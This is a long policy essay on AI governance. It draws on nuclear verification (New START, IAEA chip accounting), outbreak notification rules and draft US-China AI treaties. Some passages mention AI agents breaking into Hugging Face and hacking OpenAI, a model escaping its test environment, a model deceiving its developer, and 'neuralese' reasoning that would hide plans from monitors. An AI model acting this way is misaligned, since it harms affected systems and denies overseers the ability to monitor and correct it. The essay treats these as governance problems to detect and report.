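The first START treaty, signed in 1991, was in force from 1994 to 2009. Each side gave the other detailed data on its missiles and bombers, reported changes, shared signals from missile tests and accepted inspections. Its main successor, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists New START's verification measures as 18 inspections a year, data exchanges every six months and notice of missile launches.

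New START shows how inspectors can check a count without learning much else. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, which inspectors could compare with the latest list. At a missile base, they chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US still judged that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits, although it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification, and Donald Trump called this a good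 idea but apparently never formally replied. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that the two countries had no binding limits on their arsenals and were not negotiating new ones.

New START's inspections worked well for nine years, but politics ended the treaty. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the US has tended to withdraw from them, sometimes when the other side was complying. Cheating doesn't always end cooperation. Egel and Vaynman note that the US kept negotiating with the Soviet Union in the 1980s even though a Soviet radar violated an earlier treaty.

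Despite their hostility, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their civilian nuclear facilities under a 1988 agreement not to attack the facilities listed. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and either country could leave a site off its list. But each has a reason to declare its sites, because the agreement protects only those on the list. A similar exchange for AI data centres could ease the worry that declaring a site makes it a target, though it would still reveal the locations to a state that planned to attack.

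### Chips in place of plutonium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the equivalent of plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a frontier developer needs many of them. With chips in that role, the other parts of the nuclear system have rough equivalents in AI.

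| Nuclear practice | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| List of nuclear material at a plant | List of chips at a data centre, by serial number | No international body can demand one |
| Declared reactor or enrichment plant | Declared data centre | Commercial services use the same buildings and chips |
| Significant quantity | Threshold of training compute | The dangerous amount changes |
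| Seals and cameras | Checks on what chips are doing | A chip can change tasks without moving |
| Search for undeclared plants | Search for undeclared data centres | Chips give off no radiation |
| START notifications and data exchanges | Notice of large training runs, regular totals of compute | The figures may reveal commercial or military plans |

Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools. For each, she asked how complex an AI version would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She describes three in detail.

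She rates a public database as the most feasible. The agency's system collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. An AI version could add patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reports by developers a middling rating because they depend on goodwill. She gives a low rating to a compulsory list of hardware, covering chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment, because it would need an authority with the power to demand it.

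This order is almost the reverse of how much each tool could reveal about a secret project. A database of public information can show that a company is buying land and electricity, but it will mostly miss what the company hides. A hardware list, kept confidential like nuclear declarations, would give inspectors specific items to check. Krawec's low rating reflects the lack of an institution more than any technical obstacle.

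Chips would be easier to count than plutonium because they are whole objects. A stock of 100,000 chips should still number 100,000 at the next visit, with no 1% measurement error. But inspectors would have to watch replacements. Unless someone checked the scrap, an operator could falsely report that 5% of the chips had failed in a year and send those 5,000 working chips to a secret site.

### Where chips and plutonium differ

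A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg however long a state takes to use it. A developer can reach the same amount of training compute with many chips in a short time or with fewer chips in a longer one. Take California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice:

| Length of training | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
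|---|---|
| 30 days | about 96,000 |
| 100 days | about 29,000 |
| 1 year | about 8,000 |

Monthly inspections could catch a secret run on 29,000 diverted chips before it finished, but annual inspections might not. With chips four times as fast, 24,000 could finish the run within a month. Better training methods would further reduce the number of chips needed. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then in a little over three years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. Legislators chose the 10²⁶ threshold, and nothing physical happens when a model crosses it. An AI agreement would need someone with the authority to keep revising its thresholds, which the IAEA has rarely had to do.

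The nuclear comparison is weakest where copying is concerned. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original or any chips. Hatz notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Nuclear treaties concentrate on materials because governments can't recall knowledge once it spreads, and weights spread in much the same way. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while AI weapons will be neither. That is right about copies, but few organisations can afford a leading training run. Copying is therefore less of a problem for a rule that aims to reveal who is training frontier models than for one that aims to stop models from spreading. The first rule would miss a state that stole a model, although running many copies at once would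 still take a lot of chips.

Widespread civilian use of AI chips makes a violation harder to recognise. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections and other checks a year at some 1,300 facilities, and most of the world outside them has no reason to keep plutonium. Companies everywhere, however, use AI chips for ordinary business. A size threshold would exclude most of these companies, but the largest data centres both train models and serve customers. One of the works in Hatz's review draws a comparison with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Under that treaty, finding such a missile was enough to establish a violation. No type of chip is used only for secret training, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Barnard and colleagues feared that inspectors of nuclear plants would face the same problem.

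Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle to inspecting AI development than critics suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while companies lead in AI. But international inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a state can legally require its companies to admit them. A bigger complication is that AI developers often rent computing power abroad. A data centre's host country can count the chips without knowing what the tenant is training, and the tenant's home country may know about the training but have no right to enter the building. The host country would therefore have to declare the chips, and the home country the training.

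Some critics in Hatz's review also say that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. This may matter less than it seems, since the Baruch Plan failed only 16 months after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the more awkward difference that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, more of them add little, while the military value of AI has no obvious ceiling. Under New START, the US could tolerate the possibility that Russia had slightly more than 1,550 warheads. If a single hidden data centre could produce a decisive lead, an AI agreement would need to detect much smaller violations than New START did.

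## The disease-control model of prompt notification

Nuclear inspections follow a schedule, which is too slow for warning other countries about an emergency. Disease control relies more on prompt notification. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that finds a dangerous outbreak must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within days. WHO members adopted the current version in 2005. It took effect in 2007 and binds nearly every country.

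### How a country decides whether to report

For four diseases, a single case is enough: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and any new subtype of influenza in humans. For other potentially international events, including illnesses that nobody can identify, national health officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
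- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is both serious and unusual, so officials have to report it even without evidence that it spreads between people. Food poisoning at a wedding may be serious for the guests, but officials would normally answer no to the other three questions. They might have to report it if the contaminated food came from a supplier that exports.

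National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report from a hospital or local office, and then 24 hours to notify the WHO. The 24-hour limit therefore allows up to three days from when the national government hears of the event, not counting any earlier delay at a local office. After the first notice, the country must keep sending details such as laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths.

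The WHO can use news reports, messages from doctors or information from other countries without waiting for an official notice, and it can keep its source confidential if it has good reason. Before acting on a report, it must ask the country concerned to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments. It can't send investigators without the country's consent.

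The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts and the affected country. The WHO then issues non-binding recommendations, for example on screening travellers, which lapse after three months unless it renews them. A country that goes further and blocks travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must send the WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours, but the WHO can only ask it to reconsider. The regulations contain no penalty for a country that reports late or imposes an unjustified ban.

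### SARS, Covid-19 and Omicron

The 2005 regulations were largely a response to SARS, a severe respiratory disease that emerged in southern China and killed 774 people worldwide. The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002. China sent the WHO its first official report 87 days later, on 11 February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation. Later that month, an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April, a retired military surgeon revealed that hospitals in Beijing were hiding cases. China then dismissed its health minister and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339.

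China broke no reporting rule by staying silent about SARS in the winter of 2002–03, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The four questions in the 2005 revision would have required China to report SARS before anyone had named it. This is an important argument against listing specific dangers in advance.

Covid-19 tested the new rules. On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia with no known cause. WHO staff found the notice online and picked up a report from ProMED, an email service that circulates news of outbreaks. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January, about a day late under the regulations. The world still learned of the outbreak within about a month of the first known case, compared with three months for SARS.

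China's follow-up was worse than its first notice. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced most or all of the virus's genome by 3 January, but nobody published it until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official approval. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. By then, police in Wuhan had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the WHO, which declared an emergency on 30 January, could have done so a week earlier. But faster reporting would have helped only governments that were prepared to act, and the panel also concluded that many wasted February by waiting to see what would happen.

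South Africa did almost exactly what the regulations require. Scientists there and in Botswana noticed a heavily mutated form of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union and the US soon followed. South Africa's government called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists later found the variant, by then named Omicron, in samples taken in the Netherlands before the bans began. The bans did little harm to the countries that imposed them but deprived southern Africa of much of its Christmas tourist season.

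### Why early reporters lose

A government that reports an outbreak loses trade and tourism immediately, and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Cholera cost Peru an estimated $770 million in 1991, largely because other countries stopped buying its food.

Some invented numbers show how this affects the decision. Suppose a country that reports at once loses 10 points in trade but gets outside help worth 1, for a net loss of 9. If it hides the outbreak and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If the outbreak becomes known, it loses 12, because the disease has spread further and nobody trusts it. A government that cares only about these losses will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 75%. If other countries treated prompt reporters more gently, so that they lost 6 points in trade instead of 10, the government would report if it thought the chance was above 42%.

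The regulations mainly work by raising the chance that a hidden outbreak will be exposed. A government that knows the WHO reads the local news and listens to doctors has less hope of hiding an outbreak. The regulations do much less to protect countries from the consequences of reporting one, as South Africa found.

The WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in many countries. Countries also set up a committee to help each other comply, but it can't punish anyone. The US rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

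The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to reward countries for sharing pathogen samples and data. The idea goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produced, at least half of that for free.

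Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex that settles how this exchange works. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by the World Health Assembly of May 2026. Early that year, they were still divided over whether companies must sign a contract before they get any samples or data, and over what companies owe when there is no pandemic. The agreement also needs 60 ratifications before it can enter into force. Almost everyone in this field accepts the duty to report, but governments have found it very hard to agree on what recipients owe in return for early information.

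### A ban without inspectors

The same governments never created a way to check that nobody was turning diseases into weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

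The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians, along with the US and Britain, and violated it from the start. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

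Secrecy also misled the cheaters. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the US was running a secret programme of its own, although it had ended its offensive work in 1969. He changed his mind when he visited American sites in December 1991. American openness alone probably would not have stopped Soviet leaders, who had other reasons to want these weapons, but it would have removed one of their justifications.

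Countries spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The US rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of American companies and of US defences against biological attack. The first argument has some force, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. Since 1987, members have been expected to send each other annual declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't send them, and nobody checks those that arrive. A rule that required incident reports for AI but provided no way to investigate them could fail as the response to Sverdlovsk did, when the government responsible for the outbreak supplied the explanation.

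### Notification after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union also kept quiet about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. Two days later, monitors at a Swedish power station detected radiation that hadn't come from the station itself, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

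The convention applies to an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country where it happens must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected. It must then supply facts that help others protect themselves, such as the exact time and place, the probable cause, the amount released and the weather. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

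The speed of these negotiations is encouraging for a similar rule on AI, but governments could agree quickly because the convention required so little. It sets no deadline in hours, lets the reporting country judge whether an accident is serious enough, and has no penalties. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant that processes nuclear fuel. Russia has never acknowledged an accident there. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, it could also argue that it had nothing to report.

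Radiation and viruses are easier to detect from abroad than AI incidents. A foreign laboratory can detect ruthenium or sequence a virus, whatever the responsible government claims. An AI model that escapes its test environment may leave traces on other people's computers, but these can look like the work of an ordinary hacker. A model that deceives its developer inside a private data centre leaves no trace abroad. The chance of exposure is therefore lower, so by the reasoning above, an AI rule would need to do more than the health regulations to reduce the drawbacks of reporting or increase those of staying silent.

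### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026. They had discussed an official AI dialogue in May, when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing, but had not set one up. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then announced the result.

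*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements together. The American one promises a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet "by November 2026". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese announcement nevertheless refers to "AI incidents".

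The announcements commit the two countries to setting up a channel but don't oblige either to use it. As Berkowitz points out, it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides did agree to sign a memorandum of understanding for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel is best understood as a political promise that either country could ignore without breaking a treaty.

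| | Health regulations | 1986 nuclear convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| What triggers a report | Yes to two of four questions | A release that may affect another country's safety | "Incidents", with no published definition |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | None published |
| Who can ask about a rumour | The WHO, which is owed a reply within 24 hours | Affected countries, once there has been a notice | No published right to a reply |
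| Penalty for silence | None | None | None |

In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says an advantage of this modest design is that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents could help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. This would be valuable if, for example, an American model accidentally attacked a Chinese bank and China had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate.

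But a hotline works only if someone answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok also interviewed, doubts whether the countries will use the AI channel effectively and notes that private companies have no part in it. That is a serious gap because in the US a company is usually the first to learn of an incident.

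China seems to have wanted firmer rules, at least in public. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss at the November AI dialogue?") carries a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It argues that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Someone involved in the Chinese side of the talks told the account that time had been too short in September and that specific issues would wait until November. The commentary does not commit the Chinese government to anything, but its list closely matches what the health regulations specify, and the item on failure to report goes further than they do.

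The November talks don't appear to have settled any of this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

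Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result Bessent announced was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He didn't mention the incident channel in the remarks that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement to establish minimum safety guardrails, but this is thin evidence of a concrete commitment. Trump rejected worldwide regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

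The US had also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. China has long wanted these controls eased, and Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*, note that the September summit did not ease them either. A country that fears new restrictions has a reason to hide embarrassing incidents, much as one that fears travel bans has a reason to hide an outbreak.

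### An AI incident and the four questions

The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face shows how a fuller rule might work. Lim and Kok say 700 OpenAI agents were involved. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says the agents also hacked OpenAI.

The health questions need some changes to fit AI. This table applies one possible version to the break-in and, for comparison, to an imaginary case in which a company finds that an unreleased model is suddenly much better at AI research than anyone expected.

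| Question for AI | Hugging Face break-in | Unexpected leap in a secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the actual or likely harm serious? | Probably: an intruder could tamper with files that many organisations download | No harm so far |
| Is the model's behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of effects in other countries? | Yes: the platform has users worldwide | Not while the model stays inside the company |
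| Is there a significant risk that other countries will impose restrictions or retaliate? | Possibly | Yes, if they find out |
| Must the country report it? | Yes | Yes |

The break-in easily meets the test for notification. Even if officials decided that the harm was minor, they would still clearly answer yes to two of the questions. The US would have up to 48 hours to assess the incident and 24 more to notify China. In its first notice, the US could report what the models had done, whether they were still active, and which addresses and stolen passwords they had used, so that Chinese companies could search their own systems for the same intruders. It wouldn't need to disclose anything about how OpenAI built the models.

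The second case shows a flaw in copying the health rule. The rule's fourth question makes sense for a disease, because a country that expects travel bans probably has an outbreak that others need to know about. For AI, the same question would lead a government to report whatever would most alarm its rival. That would turn a rule about accidents into a rule about capabilities, and could speed up a race. Negotiators could drop the fourth question and require a yes to two of the remaining three, which would still cover the break-in but not the leap in capability. Countries that also wanted to know about such leaps could agree on a separate disclosure duty with its own safeguards.

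The three-day timetable would also depend on national law. The US government can't notify China of an incident it hasn't heard about, and California's law covers only some incidents and gives companies 15 days to report them. If American companies had to tell the government within three days, China could hear within six days.

A notification deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, as in Anthropic's January case. The health regulations require every country to maintain the laboratories and local reporting needed to detect outbreaks, though many poor countries still fall short. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to keep records of what their models do during tests and internal use, and to search those records regularly.

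## Draft treaties and transparency plans for AI

Existing international agreements on AI exempt most of what a secret project would do. Several groups have drafted stricter ones, and the groups disagree most about whether algorithms should be published. The AI Futures Project would have nearly all of them published, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would make it illegal to publish the most important ones.

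### What existing agreements exempt

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding treaty on AI. Its members must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also require transparency suited to each use, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and have a system for assessing and reducing risks. Each country must report to the others on what it has done within two years of joining, but the convention provides no inspectors.

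The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A military project could therefore train the most capable model in the world without having to report it to anyone. It is less clear whether the research exemption covers a company's unreleased model, since the company's own staff may already be using it. Either way, the convention lets each country decide how to deal with private companies that aren't working for the government. The US signed the convention in 2024, but China took no part in the negotiations.

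Other international arrangements are voluntary or have no power to demand information. Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, companies can publish answers to a standard set of questions about how they manage risks. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and a regular dialogue between governments, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises existing research, so it will learn about a hidden model only if someone else reveals it.

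### Frameworks, limits and monopolies

One way to strengthen these weak duties is to agree on the institutions first. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. Countries would first agree on broad goals, such as sharing the benefits of AI and managing cross-border risks, then add detailed duties in separate protocols. A few countries with advanced AI could sign a protocol on the most urgent dangers without waiting for everyone else.

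This approach worked quickly for the ozone layer. Governments adopted a framework convention with almost no specific obligations in 1985 and agreed two years later to cut the chemicals responsible. It was slower for the climate, where the first binding targets took effect 13 years after the 1992 framework convention. The Pandemic Agreement has the same structure, and the dispute over its annex shows how a framework can postpone the hardest question, which for AI is what countries must disclose. A framework convention without a disclosure protocol would leave secret projects as they are, and AI could change a great deal during even two years of negotiation.

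*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, compares the main options for a stricter regime. Under non-proliferation, the countries that have a dangerous technology keep it from others and accept some norms on its use. Under verified limits, rivals keep their own projects but prove to each other that they are staying within agreed bounds. Under an international monopoly, one joint organisation does the dangerous work and everyone else is banned from it, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

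These options need very different amounts of openness. Non-proliferation mostly needs better secrecy, because the leading countries have to guard their weights and methods from everyone else, and they learn little about each other. Verified limits require the most openness between rivals. A monopoly would let its members see everything inside the joint project, but they would still have to search for competing projects outside it. The AI Futures Project and MIRI both propose verified limits centred on the US and China, and MIRI adds non-proliferation measures against countries that stay out.

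### The AI Futures Project's four regimes

The AI Futures Project published its scenario, Plan A, in July 2026. In it, an agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

Any version of the plan has to meet three conditions. Each government must be able to check how the other's chips are being used without relying on trust. The weights must be safe even from a hostile state's spies, because stolen weights would help secret projects and make misuse easier. And customers must keep their access to frontier models, since using a model tells people more than reading a summary of its test results. The project considered four regimes, though the last would rule out new frontier models:

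| Regime | Who can see the research | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with redacted reports for others | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research is banned | No new algorithms to leak |

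Filtered transparency would place researchers and their chips inside a guarded boundary. American and Chinese auditors would also work there and write reports, which both governments would approve before release. Redactions could range from almost nothing to almost everything. The main source of leaks would be the researchers, who would go home knowing the methods.

Algorithmic security is meant to prevent that leak by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and cutting off their communications. Even written reports become suspect, because someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in them. But if almost nothing comes out, people outside can't tell whether the auditors are doing their job. Governments would be trusting a small group they could hardly supervise, which is close to the problem disclosure was meant to solve.

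A shutdown needs the least openness about research. Countries would declare their chips and admit inspectors, but with no large-scale research under way, nobody would have to show their algorithms to a rival. In Plan A's scenario, a shutdown lasts for about six months in 2029.

### How near-total transparency would work

The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency. Its plan separates inference data centres, which run finished models for customers, from research data centres, where companies train models and run experiments. Inference data centres would accept any request, but only verified model outputs could leave, to protect the weights. Several companies would have research buildings on the same campus and would still own and operate them, while American and Chinese monitors made sure that each one kept complete records.

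The records would go into three databases. The first would hold the weights, some training data and a few other sensitive details, and no human could read it directly. The second would hold everything else, including the code, the instructions given to AI systems and their written reasoning. Outsiders couldn't browse it directly, but anyone could request material from it. Whatever left the site would be copied into the third database, which would be public.

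A limit of about 1 megabyte per second on outgoing data would help prevent the theft of model weights while letting text out quickly. A megabyte holds roughly as much text as a long novel, so a description of a new training method could leave in under a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. Copying it would take about 12 days even if a thief could use the entire connection, compared with 13 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit link. Twelve days isn't very long, so the limit depends on people noticing the theft. They would have a chance to do so because every outgoing byte becomes public. The limit doesn't apply to the weights of finished models on their way to inference data centres, which would need separate protection.

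Because the connection would be slow, users would bid for space on it in a continuous auction. They could avoid some of the wait by sending an AI to read the records on site and write a short report. Members of the public could also rent chips inside the research data centres and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers. Kokotajlo's more modest 2025 proposal would have given at least 10,000 outside researchers access to internal models.

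The plan would require less openness about how people use AI. AIs that do AI research would stay inside the research data centres under special controls. Those that help with dangerous work, such as making chips or studying engineered pandemics, would run in inference data centres that kept logs, and guards would physically carry the logs to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Ordinary users could keep their conversations private, but only models behind the frontier would come with a guarantee that nothing was stored.

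### Why publish the algorithms?

The project's main argument is that governments will regulate AI badly if the evidence is secret. Officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new training methods to allow, and the only experts who had seen the evidence would be employees of the companies being regulated. Showing it to rival companies would help, since they would gladly report each other's recklessness, but they would still share an interest in weak rules. If the evidence is public, any competent outsider can find a mistake in a safety case, and a court or legislature can tell whether a company's complaint about a regulator is justified.

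The project also expects publication to weaken the race. Much of a company's lead comes from methods its competitors don't have. The project's example is "neuralese", a hypothetical way for AI systems to reason in strings of numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers would regret losing the text, because it lets people monitor what an AI is planning. But each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does. If every experiment were public, a company would see at once that nobody else was trying it, and would gain little by going first because everyone could copy the result.

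This is the strongest reason to publish methods as well as test scores, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can restrain each other only if cheating is discovered fairly soon. But the argument probably goes too far in treating a published method as worthless to its inventor. A company with more chips could use the method sooner, and a lead of a few weeks might be enough if AI research were moving very fast. Besides relying on incentives, the plan would have the two governments limit how quickly companies improve their algorithms, so that most progress came from using more computing power.

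Publishing a record of each step of training would also make it harder to abuse power. A company or government could train an AI to serve its own interests while appearing to serve its users. With a public record, the people responsible would have to hide the evidence from everyone, whereas under filtered transparency they might only need a few busy or sympathetic auditors to overlook it. A forbidden training run would also be harder to hide, because the people planning it couldn't predict how strangers might analyze the logs.

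### What it would cost

The clearest drawback is that secret projects could read the research too. The leak estimates suggest that this is a smaller problem than it looks. If 47% of progress would escape even under filtered transparency, total transparency adds only 20 percentage points. The total stays below 100% because many improvements come from large datasets, which would remain in the closed database.

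These percentages are weak evidence. The AI Futures Project calls them very rough and says its members aren't security experts. The percentages also don't show how soon a secret project would get each new method. Under total transparency, it could use a method the day after it was discovered, while under filtered transparency it might wait months for a researcher to talk about it. A country that needed only a short lead would care more about that delay than about the final percentage.

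Publication can't be undone. If governments found after two years that they had been too open, they could stop publishing new methods, but those already published would remain on computers around the world. People could apply them to open-weight models they had already downloaded, without access to a research data centre. The project's answer is to prevent dangerous algorithms from being invented, so the arrangement depends on the limits on research.

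The project also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan. It prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone more worried about secret projects could accept most of its reasoning and still choose filtered transparency.

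### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft of November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing AI. The US and China would lead a coalition that set limits by training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
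|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban's compute threshold is one-hundredth of the one in California's disclosure law. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much compute as the ban would allow. To stop developers from evading the ban by improving old models, the draft also prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

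Under the November version, a French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, for example, would have to give the coalition's technical body its training code and supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would check that it used only methods from an approved list, and either could refuse approval. They couldn't take away data or storage devices, but they would still learn a lot about how the company worked. Information about declared runs would also go to the US and China, which would reassure those two governments but probably worry others. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative text on the website of the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead have an international agency keep the details confidential unless it found a violation. If the agency didn't reply within 30 days, the company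 could normally go ahead.

Each country would also have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared sites and list them by type, location and, where possible, serial number. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the coalition had certified its destruction, so an operator couldn't divert good chips by reporting them as scrap.

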